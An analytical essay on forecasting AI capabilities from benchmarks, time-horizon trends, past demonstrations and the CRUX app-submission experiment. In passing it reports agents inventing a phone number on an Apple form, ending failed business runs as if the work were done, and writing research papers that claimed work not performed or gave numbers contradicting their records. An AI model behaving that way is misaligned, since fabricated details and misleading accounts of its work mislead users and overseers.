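All these figures assume that the curve's steepness doesn't change as models improve, so that the 80% horizon grows as fast as the 50% horizon. If companies get better at making their models consistent, the curve will become steeper and the delay shorter. The starting ratio is uncertain too. If GPT-5's true 80% horizon is 50 minutes, which would be consistent with the larger errors METR has found in its curves, the delay from 50% to 80% falls to about 10 months at the slower pace and 5 at the faster one.

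The delay could also be longer than the table suggests. METR's trend comes mainly from software tasks that a program can grade, and Naam's comparison suggested that OpenAI's horizon for real work was growing more slowly. The formula gives an average over many tasks of the same length, so it doesn't apply to a particular task that the agent already does every time, or to one that it keeps failing for a reason that longer horizons won't fix, such as lacking access to a database. The curve is only an extrapolation near 99%.

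### How long it took in the past

Past cases can be used to check the calculation, and Humanity's Last Exam is one of the fast ones. When Phan and colleagues introduced it in *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), the best score on the full set was 8%. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026), by the journalist Timothy B. Lee, put the leading score at 44.7% in April 2026. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 74.2% for Fable 5.2. The model was allowed to use tools for that score. The comparison therefore overstates the improvement in the model itself, but a user who wants answers can use the tools too.

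Lee also gives the history of MMLU, an older multiple-choice test covering dozens of subjects. GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023. Scores then levelled off near 90%, partly because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors. Even a model that never made a mistake would score below 95%.

Driverless cars took much longer. In 2004 DARPA, the US military's research agency, offered a prize for a vehicle that could drive itself about 140 miles through the Mojave Desert, and no entrant got further than eight. In October 2005, five vehicles finished a similar course of 132 miles. Waymo, which began as a Google project, started offering the public rides with no human driver around Phoenix, Arizona, in October 2020. Karpathy's perfect ride in 2014 came nine years after the first successes and six years before that service. Waymo now sells driverless rides in several American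 cities, but still only within areas it has selected.

| Task | Early result | Later result | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short news stories | February 2019: GPT-2's best-known story took ten tries | May 2020: readers could barely tell GPT-3's unselected articles from human ones | 15 months |
| Humanity's Last Exam | January 2025: 8% | November 2026: 74%, with tools | 22 months |
| MMLU | 2020: 44% | 2023: 86% | About 3 years |
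| Freelance projects (Remote Labor Index) | October 2025: 2.5% | July 2026: 16% | Unfinished after 9 months |
| Driverless cars | October 2005: five vehicles finish a desert race | October 2020: public rides with no driver in one area | 15 years |

The cases use different standards, since a 74% success rate that is acceptable on an exam would be far too low for a taxi. They are also too few, and too deliberately varied, to give a useful average. The unfinished case still belongs in the table, because counting only tasks that AI has already mastered would leave out the slowest ones and make the typical delay look too short.

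### Why some delays are so much longer

A driverless taxi service needs a much higher success rate than a model taking an exam, because a driving mistake can kill someone, while a wrong answer on Humanity's Last Exam loses one mark. American drivers have roughly one fatal crash per 100 million miles, so finishing a 132-mile course is almost no evidence that a car is as safe as a human driver. Even with no fatal crashes, a fleet would need to drive about 300 million miles to show with 95% confidence that its fatal crash rate was no worse than the human one. Less serious crashes provide evidence sooner, but collecting it still takes years.

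Mistakes that are hard to notice also lengthen the delay. An exam's answer key makes it easy to find failures and to train on successes, but in business tasks, failures can look like successes. *One Success Isn't Reliability* examined almost 80,000 failed runs by 12 models. In 81% of them, the agent had changed at least one record and then ended the conversation normally, so a manager who read only its last message could easily have thought the work was done. A company that can't detect such failures can't measure or improve its agent's success rate.

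The delay also depends on how varied the conditions are. The desert race had a fixed route with no pedestrians or ordinary traffic, whereas a taxi has to deal with roadworks, cyclists and police officers directing traffic. Office work can vary similarly. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on 69% of attempts at the retail tasks in the business benchmark, but on only 8% of attempts at the car insurance tasks.

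The audit test shows how much delays can differ even within one job. Huang and colleagues found that the 11 models had an average pass rate of 95% for checking that a company's list of accounting entries was complete, but only 4% for auditing accounts receivable, the money that customers owe a company. Auditors estimated that the first task takes a person two to four hours and the second six to ten. Time horizons would therefore predict some of the difference, but the second task is also harder in other ways. In some failures, for example, the agent relied on the client's own report of payments received when it should have used the bank statement.

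A forecast that "AI will do audits dependably" has no single delay, because the delay differs between the tasks in an audit. One task is nearly dependable, while another may need several more generations of models.

### Choosing a reference class

A reference class is the group of past cases that a forecaster uses to estimate a base rate. The choice of class often affects the forecast more than any later calculation. Suppose an insurance company's AI agent handles a claim correctly for the first time in December 2026, when its success rate is about 10%. The company wants to know when the agent will handle 90% of claims correctly on the first attempt.

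| Reference class | Delay | When the agent reaches 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Exams and short texts | 15 months to 3 years | Early 2028 to late 2029 |
| Software tasks, using METR's trend | 28 to 54 months | Spring 2029 to mid-2031 |
| Driverless cars | 15 years | Late 2041 |

Using driverless cars instead of exams as the reference class moves the date by more than a decade, while doubling METR's doubling time moves the middle estimate by only about two years. To reduce the risk of choosing a class because it gives the expected answer, a forecaster can first describe the task, including how serious a mistake would be, how easily someone can check the work and how much the conditions vary. The forecaster can then list past cases that match the description, including unfinished ones, before looking up how long they took.

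The insurance claims are closest to the software tasks. A program can check some of the work, and the company can usually reverse a wrong payment, so driverless cars are a poor match. But claims come from real customers and involve judgment about what happened, so exams are a poor match too. If several classes seem plausible, the forecaster can estimate a probability from each and take a weighted average. For example, the forecaster might put the chance of reaching 90% by the end of 2028 at 60% if claims are like exams, 25% if they are like software tasks, and 1% if they are like driving. With weights of 20% on exams, 70% on software and 10% on driving, the combined chance is about 30%. With weights of 60%, 30% and 10%, it is about 44%.

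The company can also move its task into a different class by supervising the agent or narrowing its work. If an employee approves every payment, mistakes cost less, and an 80% success rate may be good enough. If the agent handles only broken windshields, the claims vary less and the company can compare its decisions with thousands of similar ones. Waymo similarly opened its service in one sunny area that it had mapped in detail, years before it could have offered one everywhere. A forecast should therefore state which claims the agent will handle and who will check them, because a narrow, supervised service could be dependable years before a general one.

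## How forecasts made from demonstrations have turned out

People have been making forecasts from AI demonstrations for more than 70 years. Some of the best-known were far too hopeful and others far too cautious. Few included a date and a measurable outcome, but one survey collected hundreds that did, because it happened to be open when OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024.

### Translation in 1954 and medicine in 2011

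On 7 January 1954, researchers from Georgetown University and IBM showed reporters in New York a computer that translated Russian into English. An operator who knew no Russian punched more than 60 sentences onto cards, and the machine printed the translations within seconds. Its program contained 250 words and six rules of grammar, and the team had chosen sentences that fit them. Léon Dostert, who led the Georgetown side, predicted that machines might be translating important kinds of text in several languages within five years, or perhaps three.

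The US government paid for about a decade of further research, then asked a committee known as ALPAC to review it. In its 1966 report, the committee found "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation". It also invited readers to compare recent output with the 1954 sentences, which were easier to read. The newer systems had to translate text that nobody had selected for them.

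The 1954 translations were genuine, but a team using a 250-word vocabulary and choosing its own sentences could have produced them whether general translation was three years away or fifty. The likelihood ratio between the two timelines was therefore close to 1.

Machine translation did become useful, though later than Dostert forecast, so anyone who took the ALPAC report to mean that it never would was also wrong. By 1977 a Canadian system was translating weather bulletins, a narrow task with a small vocabulary, and by 2016 Google's translation service had more than 500 million users.

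The demonstration of Watson, IBM's question-answering system, was much better. In February 2011 Watson beat the two most successful champions of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* over two televised games. The questions were new to it, and viewers saw its mistakes, such as answering "Toronto" to a question about US cities. Watson had also won 71% of 55 practice games against strong former contestants, which is good evidence of its success rate at the game.

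IBM's forecast, however, was about medicine. The day after the final broadcast, IBM and the speech-recognition company Nuance announced plans for medical products, which they expected to start selling in 18 to 24 months. IBM later sold a cancer adviser to hospitals. But the MD Anderson Cancer Center spent $62 million on a Watson project and shelved it without using it to treat patients, and in 2018 the news site STAT published extracts from internal IBM documents that described some of Watson's cancer advice as unsafe and incorrect. In January 2022 IBM agreed to sell much of its health business.

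A *Jeopardy!* question has a short answer that someone has usually written down. Choosing a cancer treatment requires interpreting incomplete notes about one patient, and specialists may disagree on the choice. More quiz games would have made the 71% figure more precise, but they would not have tested the skills needed to choose treatments.

### What OpenAI announced and what later tests found

On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced o3, a model trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI said o3 had solved about 25% of the problems in the FrontierMath benchmark, where the previous best score was 2%. The public couldn't use o3 until the following April.

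The other striking result was on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few colored grids. Most people find them easy, but GPT-4o had solved only 5%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reported that o3 solved 75.7% of 100 unpublished puzzles with six samples per puzzle, and 87.5% with 1,024. ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the benchmark, estimated the cost at $26 per puzzle for the first result and $4,560 for the second, and other estimates were several times higher. A person would solve a puzzle for about $5. OpenAI had trained the model on 75% of the public training puzzles.

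ARC Prize wrote that "All intuition about AI capabilities will need to get updated for o3." It also said that o3 still failed some very easy puzzles and so was not artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially any mental work as well as people can.

The released model did much worse on both tests. Epoch AI measured it at about 10% on FrontierMath, according to *OpenAI’s o3 claimed 25%, independent test says “try 10”* (Gülen, 2025), an article on the technology site Dataconomy. Glazer, FrontierMath's lead mathematician, said OpenAI's announcement had contained two scores, one of 10% or less and one of 25% or more. He didn't know what the higher score meant, but was fairly sure that the public couldn't get that level of performance.

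Epoch AI was not involved in OpenAI's test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists possible reasons for the gap: better software around the model, more computing power, or a different selection of problems, since OpenAI used an earlier set of 180 and Epoch AI a later set of 290. OpenAI also had an unusual advantage because it had commissioned the benchmark. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI had access to the problems and solutions, except the solutions to 50 problems that Epoch AI was setting aside. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* describes a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the material.

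On ARC-AGI, the released o3 scored 41% at its low reasoning setting and 53% at medium, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025). OpenAI confirmed that this model was different from the one in December, had less computing power available, and was not directly trained on the puzzles. On a harder second version of the test, both settings scored below 3%.

A score that covers only some of the puzzles can easily mislead, as o3's result at the high setting shows. o3 returned answers to only 37 of the 100 puzzles, and 82% of those were correct, which looks close to the December result. But the puzzles it finished first tended to be easier, so ARC Prize left the figure off its leaderboard. The result establishes only that o3 solved about 30 of the 100.

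In April 2025, customers still could not get the performance demonstrated in December 2024, but models surpassed it by the end of 2025. In December 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5% on the first version of ARC-AGI at under $12 per puzzle, nearly 400 times cheaper than the 87.5% result a year earlier. By then the best score on FrontierMath had also passed 40%.

### Forecasts made before and after the announcement

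*AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes a survey by AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress. Between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, 421 people predicted what AI would achieve by the end of 2025. OpenAI announced o3 about three weeks after the survey opened.

On FrontierMath, the median year-ahead forecast among people who answered before o3 was announced was below 24%, the score that Binksmith and colleagues credited to o3 after allowing for its cost. That forecast was therefore out of date within weeks. The median for all respondents was 40%, and the actual result was 40.7%. The median among people who answered after the announcement must have been at least 40%, because more than half of the earlier group had forecast less than 24%.

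The early forecasters therefore missed by at least 17 percentage points, while the overall median was almost exactly right. Refusing to update on the 25% score because it was expensive, unexplained and reported by a company with access to the answers would have led to a worse forecast. Those were good reasons to doubt that customers could get 25% from o3, but they had much less bearing on what the best model would score a year later.

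The match between 40% and 40.7% is partly luck, though. From November 2025, Epoch AI gave models ten times as many tokens (pieces of text) after noticing that they were increasingly running out. In June 2026, it corrected or removed 42% of the problems because of errors, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Mantell and Stewart noted that scores on the corrected version were significantly higher. With a different token limit or the corrected problems, the same models would have scored differently and the forecast would have looked less accurate.

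Epoch AI compared the median forecasts with the outcomes for all the survey's benchmarks and for company revenue. The last column below shows the actual gain as a percentage of the median forecast gain, so 100% means a perfect forecast and anything higher means the forecast was too cautious.

| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Result | Actual gain as a share of forecast gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
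| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 102% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 106% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software fixes) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 78% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 135% |
| Cybench (hacking competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 174% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 227% |

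The RE-Bench comparison is rougher than it looks because the starting score was itself a best-of-many result and the final score covers only five of the seven problems. On this scale, 1 is the score of an expert's reference solution.

For Cybench and revenue, part of the error came from the starting values. The survey gave 35% as the best score on Cybench, but a US government institute had already measured OpenAI's o1 at 45%. Some forecasters also expected companies to avoid publishing high hacking scores. The OpenAI part of the revenue figure dated from August 2024, and by December the total was about $6.4 billion. Even tripling that, which seems to have been at the high end of respondents' expectations, would have given only $19 billion.

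OpenAI had announced o3 scores for two of the five benchmarks, FrontierMath and SWE-bench Verified. On the other three, the median forecast was about right once and too low twice. Perhaps people revised their forecasts for the announced benchmarks but not enough for the others, although five benchmarks are far too few to establish that.

### The disputed software score

The median forecast for SWE-bench Verified was too high, and o3 may have been one reason. OpenAI announced that o3 had scored 71.7%. Epoch AI lists this as the best score after o3, but Binksmith and colleagues excluded it because it was the best of five attempts, and a working programmer can't use the hidden tests to pick the attempt that passes. By their count, the best score in December 2024 was 62%.

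*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* mentions "5 tries to generate a candidate patch", but this doesn't establish whether 71.7% is close to a first-attempt score. If the hidden tests judged all five tries, it is a best-of-five result. If the model tried again only when it had failed to produce a usable patch, it is close to a first-attempt score. Epoch AI's *o3* reports 62% for the released o3 in Epoch AI's own test, but that was a different model in a different set-up.

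The choice of starting point affects how accurate the forecast looks. Progress in 2025 was 78% of what the median forecaster expected if measured from 55%, but only 56% if measured from 71.7%.

Some respondents inferred from the higher score that models were improving rapidly and would soon get nearly everything right. Yet all the models Epoch AI had run had together solved 87% of the problems at least once, and the median forecaster expected a single model to beat that.

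The AI Futures Project made a similar mistake in *AI 2027*, its scenario of rapid AI progress. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* reports that the scenario started from a score of 72% and predicted 85% by mid-2025, when the best actual score was 74.5%. If the 72% was the best of five attempts, some of the apparent slowdown came from models having to reach the same score on their first attempt.

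### What the survey can show about o3

OpenAI chose the date of its announcement without regard to the survey, so the survey is a natural experiment, in which an event splits people into groups without a researcher arranging it. If the two groups were otherwise alike, the difference between their forecasts would show how much the announcement changed opinion.

But different people answered before and after the o3 announcement, and the two groups may not have been alike. The organizers found respondents through social media, a mailing list and their own networks, and the news may have attracted people who were already excited about AI. The organizers also updated the survey's reference scores several weeks after it opened, so later respondents saw different starting values as well as different news. A better experiment would ask the same people twice, or describe the announcement to a random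 half of the respondents.

The final rankings suggest that people who forecast after the announcement did better overall than those who forecast before it. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* says 138 of the ranked forecasters answered before the announcement and 275 after. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, came 41st overall and eighth in the early group, so the top 41 included 8 early forecasters (6% of their group) and 33 later ones (12% of theirs). If timing had made no difference, the chance of so few early forecasters reaching the top 41 would have been about 1 in 30.

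o3 can't account for all of this advantage, because the later group also had fresher information about everything else. Excess caution doesn't fully explain the early forecasters' errors, either. Ajeya Cotra, who finished third and had submitted her answers a week before the announcement, underestimated FrontierMath but overestimated almost every other benchmark.

Even a perfect experiment of this kind would cover only one announcement. o3 was trained to reason at length, a method other companies were quickly adopting, and AI progress was fast the following year. This case doesn't justify raising every forecast after every announcement, which would have produced poor forecasts in 1954.

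### A forecast made from a trend

The main alternative to forecasting from a demonstration is to extend a trend. On 14 January 2026, Cotra predicted the longest 50% time horizon METR would measure by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.5 then held the record, at just under five hours. Cotra later explained that the trend since 2019 implied a little less than 20 hours. Because progress might have sped up recently, she set her median at 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than 15 and a 20% chance of more than 40.

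Seven weeks later, Cotra called the forecast much too conservative. Claude Opus 4.6 had come out, with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. It had solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, but only four reliably. She also mentioned demonstrations outside METR's tests, in which agents had built a web browser and a compiler and converted a large game to run on a different system. She now guessed that the horizon would be more than 100 hours at the end of the year.

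In November, METR estimated that recent models had a time horizon of about a working week. If that means 40 hours, the January median was too low by about 0.7 doublings and the March guess was too high by at least 1.3. At the recent pace of 3.6 months per doubling, those errors are roughly three months and five months. The comparison isn't final, because December isn't over, METR has changed its tasks and newer models may do better. So far, the January forecast, which adjusted the plain trend slightly upward, has been closer than the March revision.

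Cotra was still right to raise her forecast. An estimate of 12 hours in February was good evidence that her forecast of 24 hours by December was too low. But the February estimate was very imprecise, and the browser and the compiler had unusually precise specifications, as she noted. One noisy measurement and a few selected successes justified a smaller increase than she made.

The trend forecast had a weakness too, because it depended on which trend the forecaster chose. METR later estimated that the horizon had doubled every 131 days for models released since 2023. Extrapolating at that rate from Opus 4.5's horizon in November 2025 gives about 40 hours by the end of 2026. That is very close to the November result, but nobody could have known in January that the faster trend would continue.

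### Changing dates for AGI

Forecasts of AGI are harder to check, because the predicted dates haven't arrived and forecasters define the milestone differently, but their revisions show how they respond to news. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project moved his median date from the mid-2030s before o3 to about 2031 by spring 2025. Kokotajlo's median was 2028 when *AI 2027* came out that April.

Then progress on several measures fell behind the scenario, and the group built a more careful model. By November 2025, Kokotajlo said "around 2030", and Lifland's date had returned to the mid-2030s. In early 2026, AI Futures Project put the median forecast for the full automation of coding, an earlier milestone than AGI, at 2029 for Kokotajlo and the early 2030s for Lifland.

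The dates moved again in November 2026, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They defined this as AI so good that a company would rather have it alone than the world's best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

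Their main reason was an estimate by METR that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, and that perhaps 80% of the acceleration came from AI itself. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone was multiplying the pace of progress by about 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the probability of that below 4%.

A result this surprising means that either the model or the measurement is wrong. METR wouldn't have been surprised by any overall speedup from 1.3 to 3 times, and at the bottom of that range AI's contribution would be fairly modest. Several simpler extrapolations in the update also gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028, which somewhat supports the change, although they rely on overlapping evidence.

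A weighted average, like the one for the insurance claims, can allow for doubt about the measurement. Suppose the chance of a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027 is 75% if METR's estimate is about right and 20% if it is much too high. With a 60% chance that the estimate is about right, the combined probability is 53%.

A forecaster can reasonably move a predicted date back and forth as new evidence comes in, unless they could have predicted the reversal, for example by knowing that a typical announcement shows a model at its most expensive settings.

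Forecasting benchmarks accurately doesn't show who is right about AGI either. The median respondent to the AI Digest survey expected human-level AI by 2030, and AI Futures Project noted that accurate benchmark forecasts would naively suggest the world was on track for that date. But respondents who expected it earlier or later scored about equally well. People can agree about next year's test scores and still disagree by decades about what those scores mean for the rest of the economy.

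### Forecasts that were too slow

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for experts and "superforecasters" (people with outstanding records of predicting world events). The institute asked them, among other things, when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. The median date was 2030 among the experts and 2035 among the superforecasters.

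Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, each solving five of the six problems. Experts in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had given an 8.6% chance of this happening by then, and superforecasters 2.3%.

Relevant demonstrations already existed. In February 2022, OpenAI announced that a model had proved several olympiad-style problems in Lean, including two adapted from the International Mathematical Olympiad. That June, as the tournament was starting, Google's Minerva model scored 50.3% on MATH, a set of problems from school competitions. In August 2021, paid forecasters had predicted that the best score by June 2022 would be 12.7%.

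This evidence did not prove that a gold medal was three years away, because the two adapted problems were selected examples and Minerva often reached right answers through faulty reasoning. But a forecaster who had been wrong about MATH by a factor of four had a strong reason to predict an earlier olympiad date and widen the range around it. Stronger evidence came in July 2024, when Google DeepMind's systems scored within one point of gold, although they took up to three days on some problems and people had translated the questions into Lean for them. AI reached gold a year later, so it was a mistake to dismiss the 2024 result because of the extra time and help.

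### Remembered cases and a fair sample

All these cases were also selected, because writers pick striking outcomes and leave out modest demonstrations that led to modest products on schedule. They mention Georgetown–IBM and Watson because the disappointment makes a good story, and the 2022 tournament because its forecast dates were so far off. Driverless cars are memorable for their long delay. GPT-2's unicorn story and the early Devin videos would be less well known if their successors had failed.

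Selective memory can distort a base rate in either direction. Suppose 40 of 100 demonstrations lead to dependable products within five years. If people remember 40% of the failures but only 10% of the successes, they will recall 24 failures and 4 successes and put the success rate at 14%. If they remember 40% of the successes and 10% of the failures, they will put it at 73%.

Predictions recorded in advance and graded later are better evidence. The AI Digest survey is one example, and the annual State of AI Report is another. Each year the report lists new predictions and grades those from the year before. The 2024 report predicted that an open-source model would surpass OpenAI's o1 on a range of reasoning tests, and the next year's report counted this as correct because DeepSeek-R1 had done so. Such lists include failed predictions, but the same people choose and grade the predictions, and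 they may prefer events that are easy to predict.

Nobody has yet drawn a fair sample of forecasts made from demonstrations. It could work like this:

1. **List the demonstrations.** Choose a period that ended at least five years ago, and include every AI demonstration that a few named news outlets and companies published in it. Draw 100 at random.
2. **Fix the question.** For each one, write down the task, a required success rate and a deadline, using only what people knew at the time.
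3. **Collect the forecasts.** Use dated predictions where they exist. Where none exist, apply a fixed rule, such as extending the trend on the closest benchmark, instead of asking people who may remember the outcome.
4. **Grade the outcomes.** Have people who didn't write the questions check each one, and count abandoned projects as failures.
5. **Add a comparison group.** Do the same for 100 similar tasks that no AI system had demonstrated by then.

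The value of a demonstration as evidence depends most on how often tasks without one also became dependable. If 40% of the demonstrated tasks became dependable within five years and 35% of the other tasks did too, a demonstration added very little information. If only 5% of the other tasks did, it added a great deal. With 100 tasks in each group, the margin of error on the difference would be about 13 percentage points in the first case and 11 in the second, which is small enough to distinguish a large effect from none but too large to detect a small one.

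Old demonstrations would also come from older kinds of AI, so a base rate from 2015 to 2020 might be too low for current systems. Researchers could reduce this problem by starting a second list now, with deadlines of one, two and five years, and recording the forecasts before anyone knows the results.

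## A complete forecast from a single run

In the first CRUX experiment, an agent got a simple iPhone app into Apple's App Store. The experiment is a good worked example because Kapoor and colleagues published the costs, the errors and the agent's logs. They were less interested in the programming than in the paperwork, which included security certificates, a privacy policy on a public web page, Apple's questionnaires and any objections from its reviewers.

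### What the agent did

The agent was Claude Opus 4.6 running in OpenClaw, software that lets a model operate a computer for days at a time. The team spent about eight hours and $50 preparing the computer and accounts, then did two dry runs that stopped before submission. In the real run, the agent took about 45 minutes to write a breathing-exercise app, publish the privacy policy, fill in the forms and submit everything. Apple approved the app ten days later. Checking the review status every five minutes accounted for all but about $25 of the $991 cost.

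People stepped in five times. Four times, they did so either to complete steps that Apple reserves for a person, such as approving a login, or to deal with a crash of OpenClaw. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that blaming the crash on the infrastructure rather than the agent was a "judgment call".

The fifth was avoidable. While the app was waiting for review, the agent couldn't find the Apple login details it had received earlier and asked for help. A team member suggested reusing them. The agent then found a different stored key and went back to checking the app's status.

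The agent's other error was inventing a phone number for Apple's form. Nobody intervened because nobody noticed it at the time. Apple approved the finished app even though its sound switch did nothing and its App Store screenshot had visible formatting errors.

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the agent had come extremely close to automating the whole task, and they warned Apple four weeks before publishing. Apple's reviewers raised no objections, so the experiment didn't show how the agent would handle a rejection.

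### What a single real-world run is for

An open-world evaluation usually has five features, though Kapoor and colleagues don't require all of them. It takes place in a real setting and consists of only one or a few tasks, with work that would take a person days or weeks. People may help with incidental obstacles, and the evaluators judge the result mainly by reading the logs.

The main argument for such tests is that they give early warning. A benchmark usually measures average performance under a modest budget, but what an agent can do today with a large budget and some help may soon be cheap and common. If app stores wait until agents can submit apps reliably, they will have little time to prepare for spam.

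The number of new apps has risen since then, which partly supports the warning. TechSpot's *Apple's App Store is being inundated with low-quality vibecoded apps* reports almost 560,000 new apps in the first half of 2026, compared with around 600,000 in all of 2025. But most of the increase comes from people using AI coding tools rather than agents working alone. Submissions were also rising before the experiment, so a forecaster could have predicted more apps from those figures.

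Critics usually object that a single run can't be repeated or compared with another, and Kapoor and colleagues largely accept this. Two runs of one agent may differ more than two agents do, and the internet changes between tests. Apple's review process changes too. According to Mobilegamer.biz's *App Store review times are being dragged down* (2026), Apple has expanded automated review, strengthened its detection of abuse and added safeguards against repeat submissions that don't fix earlier problems, so an agent that fails next year may be facing a harder test.

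They reply that standardization is part of what makes benchmarks unlike real work, and that outsiders can check their account against the logs. That is a good defense of the claim that an agent nearly managed the task, which is enough for an early warning. But this forecast depends on the success rate, one of the five kinds of claim a success can bear on, and the logs can't show how often the agent would complete the task.

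### The research follow-up

The project's next published test shows the risk of extending the app result to other work. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent the main questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper concerned the personas that language models adopt, and the other concerned how to detect changes in a model's data. The agent used the newer Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days and $3,000 of model use for each question, plus computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded its work as conference reviewers would.

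They rejected both results, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing faulty rented computers, but their judgment was much worse. Both gave up their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, after small and unconvincing tests. When AI reviewers repeatedly pointed out serious flaws, the agents added caveats instead of starting again. Both finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

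The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approaches. The core team also disclosed that some of its members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively. But a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, using different software, made many of the same mistakes on one of the questions.

A larger test supports the same conclusion. In *Into the Unknown*, Welleck (2026) had nine agents each write 15 follow-up papers on scientists' unpublished ideas. None of the 135 papers met all the scientists' conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often for claiming work that the agent hadn't done or reporting numbers that contradicted its records. If all nine agents had the same success rate, 135 failures would put that rate below about 2% with 95% confidence.

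Kirgis and colleagues had also asked twelve collaborators for forecasts before sharing any results. The median chance of at least a "weak accept" was 30%, so most correctly leaned against it. But nine of the eleven who answered a question about engineering were too pessimistic. They expected the agent to get stuck in a loop of errors it couldn't fix, and it didn't. Someone who generalized from the app would have made a different mistake, by being too optimistic about the research.

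### From one run to ten

Suppose we want to forecast whether such an agent will succeed unaided in at least 8 of 10 new runs of the app task. In the simplest version of this question, the agent and conditions stay the same.

With a uniform prior, every number of successes from 0 to 10 is equally likely, so each has a probability of 1/11. Three of those numbers (8, 9 and 10) are high enough, which gives 3/11, or 27%.

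Counting the CRUX run as a success makes high success rates more likely. The eleven possible results, from 0 to 10, then have weights of 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 11, which add up to 66. Counting it as a failure reverses the weights. For k successes in ten runs:

probability after a success = (k + 1) ÷ 66

probability after a failure = (11 − k) ÷ 66

| How the CRUX run counts | 8 successes | 9 successes | 10 successes | At least 8 |
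|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 1/11 | 1/11 | 1/11 | 27% |
| As a success | 9/66 | 10/66 | 11/66 | 45% |
| As a failure | 3/66 | 2/66 | 1/66 | 9% |

The same run can therefore raise the forecast to 45% or lower it to 9%, depending on how one avoidable intervention affects its grade. A forecaster who considers the two grades equally likely to be right returns to the original forecast of 27%.

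The run arguably counts as a success, because the agent lost the login details after it had submitted the app, and Apple would probably have approved the app anyway. But the question is whether the agent can do this "unaided", and an owner who had gone on holiday might have returned to find that the agent had lost track of the review. An evaluator who fails runs for giving Apple false information would fail this one even without the login problem. Apple also requires a person to approve the release, so the answer would be 0% if "unaided" were taken literally, and the question therefore has to list what help is allowed.

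Choosing a uniform prior is also a judgment. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *OpenClaw offers an agent reality check*, reports that agents using leading models fail to fully complete about four in ten of the 100 everyday tasks in a new benchmark, ShellBench. If an agent had a 60% chance of success on every task, it would have only a 17% chance of succeeding in at least 8 of 10 attempts at a given task. If it instead always completed 60% of the tasks and never completed the rest, that chance would be 60% for a randomly chosen task.

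METR's data on GPT-5 suggest that many tasks are close to all-or-nothing. Suppose an agent always succeeds at a third of tasks and never succeeds at another third, and we put a uniform prior on its success rate for the rest. Counting the CRUX run as a success would then give 82%, and counting it as a failure would give 3%, so the grading rule would matter even more than before. A purely uniform prior still seems better here, because the agent forgot something it had used earlier, which looks more like an occasional lapse than a missing ability.

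### Adjusting for selection and a year of progress

The selection checklist raises few concerns, since the team disclosed its dry runs, spending and help. The app may have been one of the more successful tests, because Princeton University's *Arvind Narayanan introduces CRUX, a platform to evaluate frontier AI capabilities* (2026) says the project had "already completed several experiments" by May. But the team doesn't report only successes, since it also published its two research failures.

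A cautious forecaster could treat the two dry runs as attempts and the published run as the best of three. That lowers the 45% to 36%. The 9% doesn't change, because under the strict rule there is no success to discount.

Now suppose the ten runs take place in May 2027, about a year after the experiment became public, with the best agent then available. The curve behind the earlier delay estimate implies that, for a given task:

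new odds of success = old odds × 2^(β × months ÷ doubling time)

With GPT-5's β of about 0.81, the odds of success grow by a factor of 2.6 in a year if time horizons double every seven months, and by a factor of 6.5 if they double every 3.6 months. Applying these factors to every possible success rate gives the following chances of at least 8 successes in 10.

| Agent | Run counts as a failure | Success, best of three | Success, no selection |
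|---|---|---|---|
| The original agent | 9% | 36% | 45% |
| A year later, slower progress | 25% | 60% | 69% |
| A year later, faster progress | 47% | 81% | 87% |

The final forecast depends on five judgments:

1. **Grading:** the CRUX run counts as a failure, because the question says "unaided". This matters most.
2. **Starting point:** the prior is uniform. An all-or-nothing prior would give a lower forecast.
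3. **Selection:** no correction, given the strict grading.
4. **Progress:** somewhere between the two rates, which gives 25–47%. Both come from software tests, and dealing with Apple's forms may improve at a different pace.
5. **Apple:** a 20% chance that stricter review or suspicion of spam spoils the test even if the agent is good enough. This is a guess, but developers have told Mobilegamer.biz that Apple flagged their games as spam or copies over generic features.

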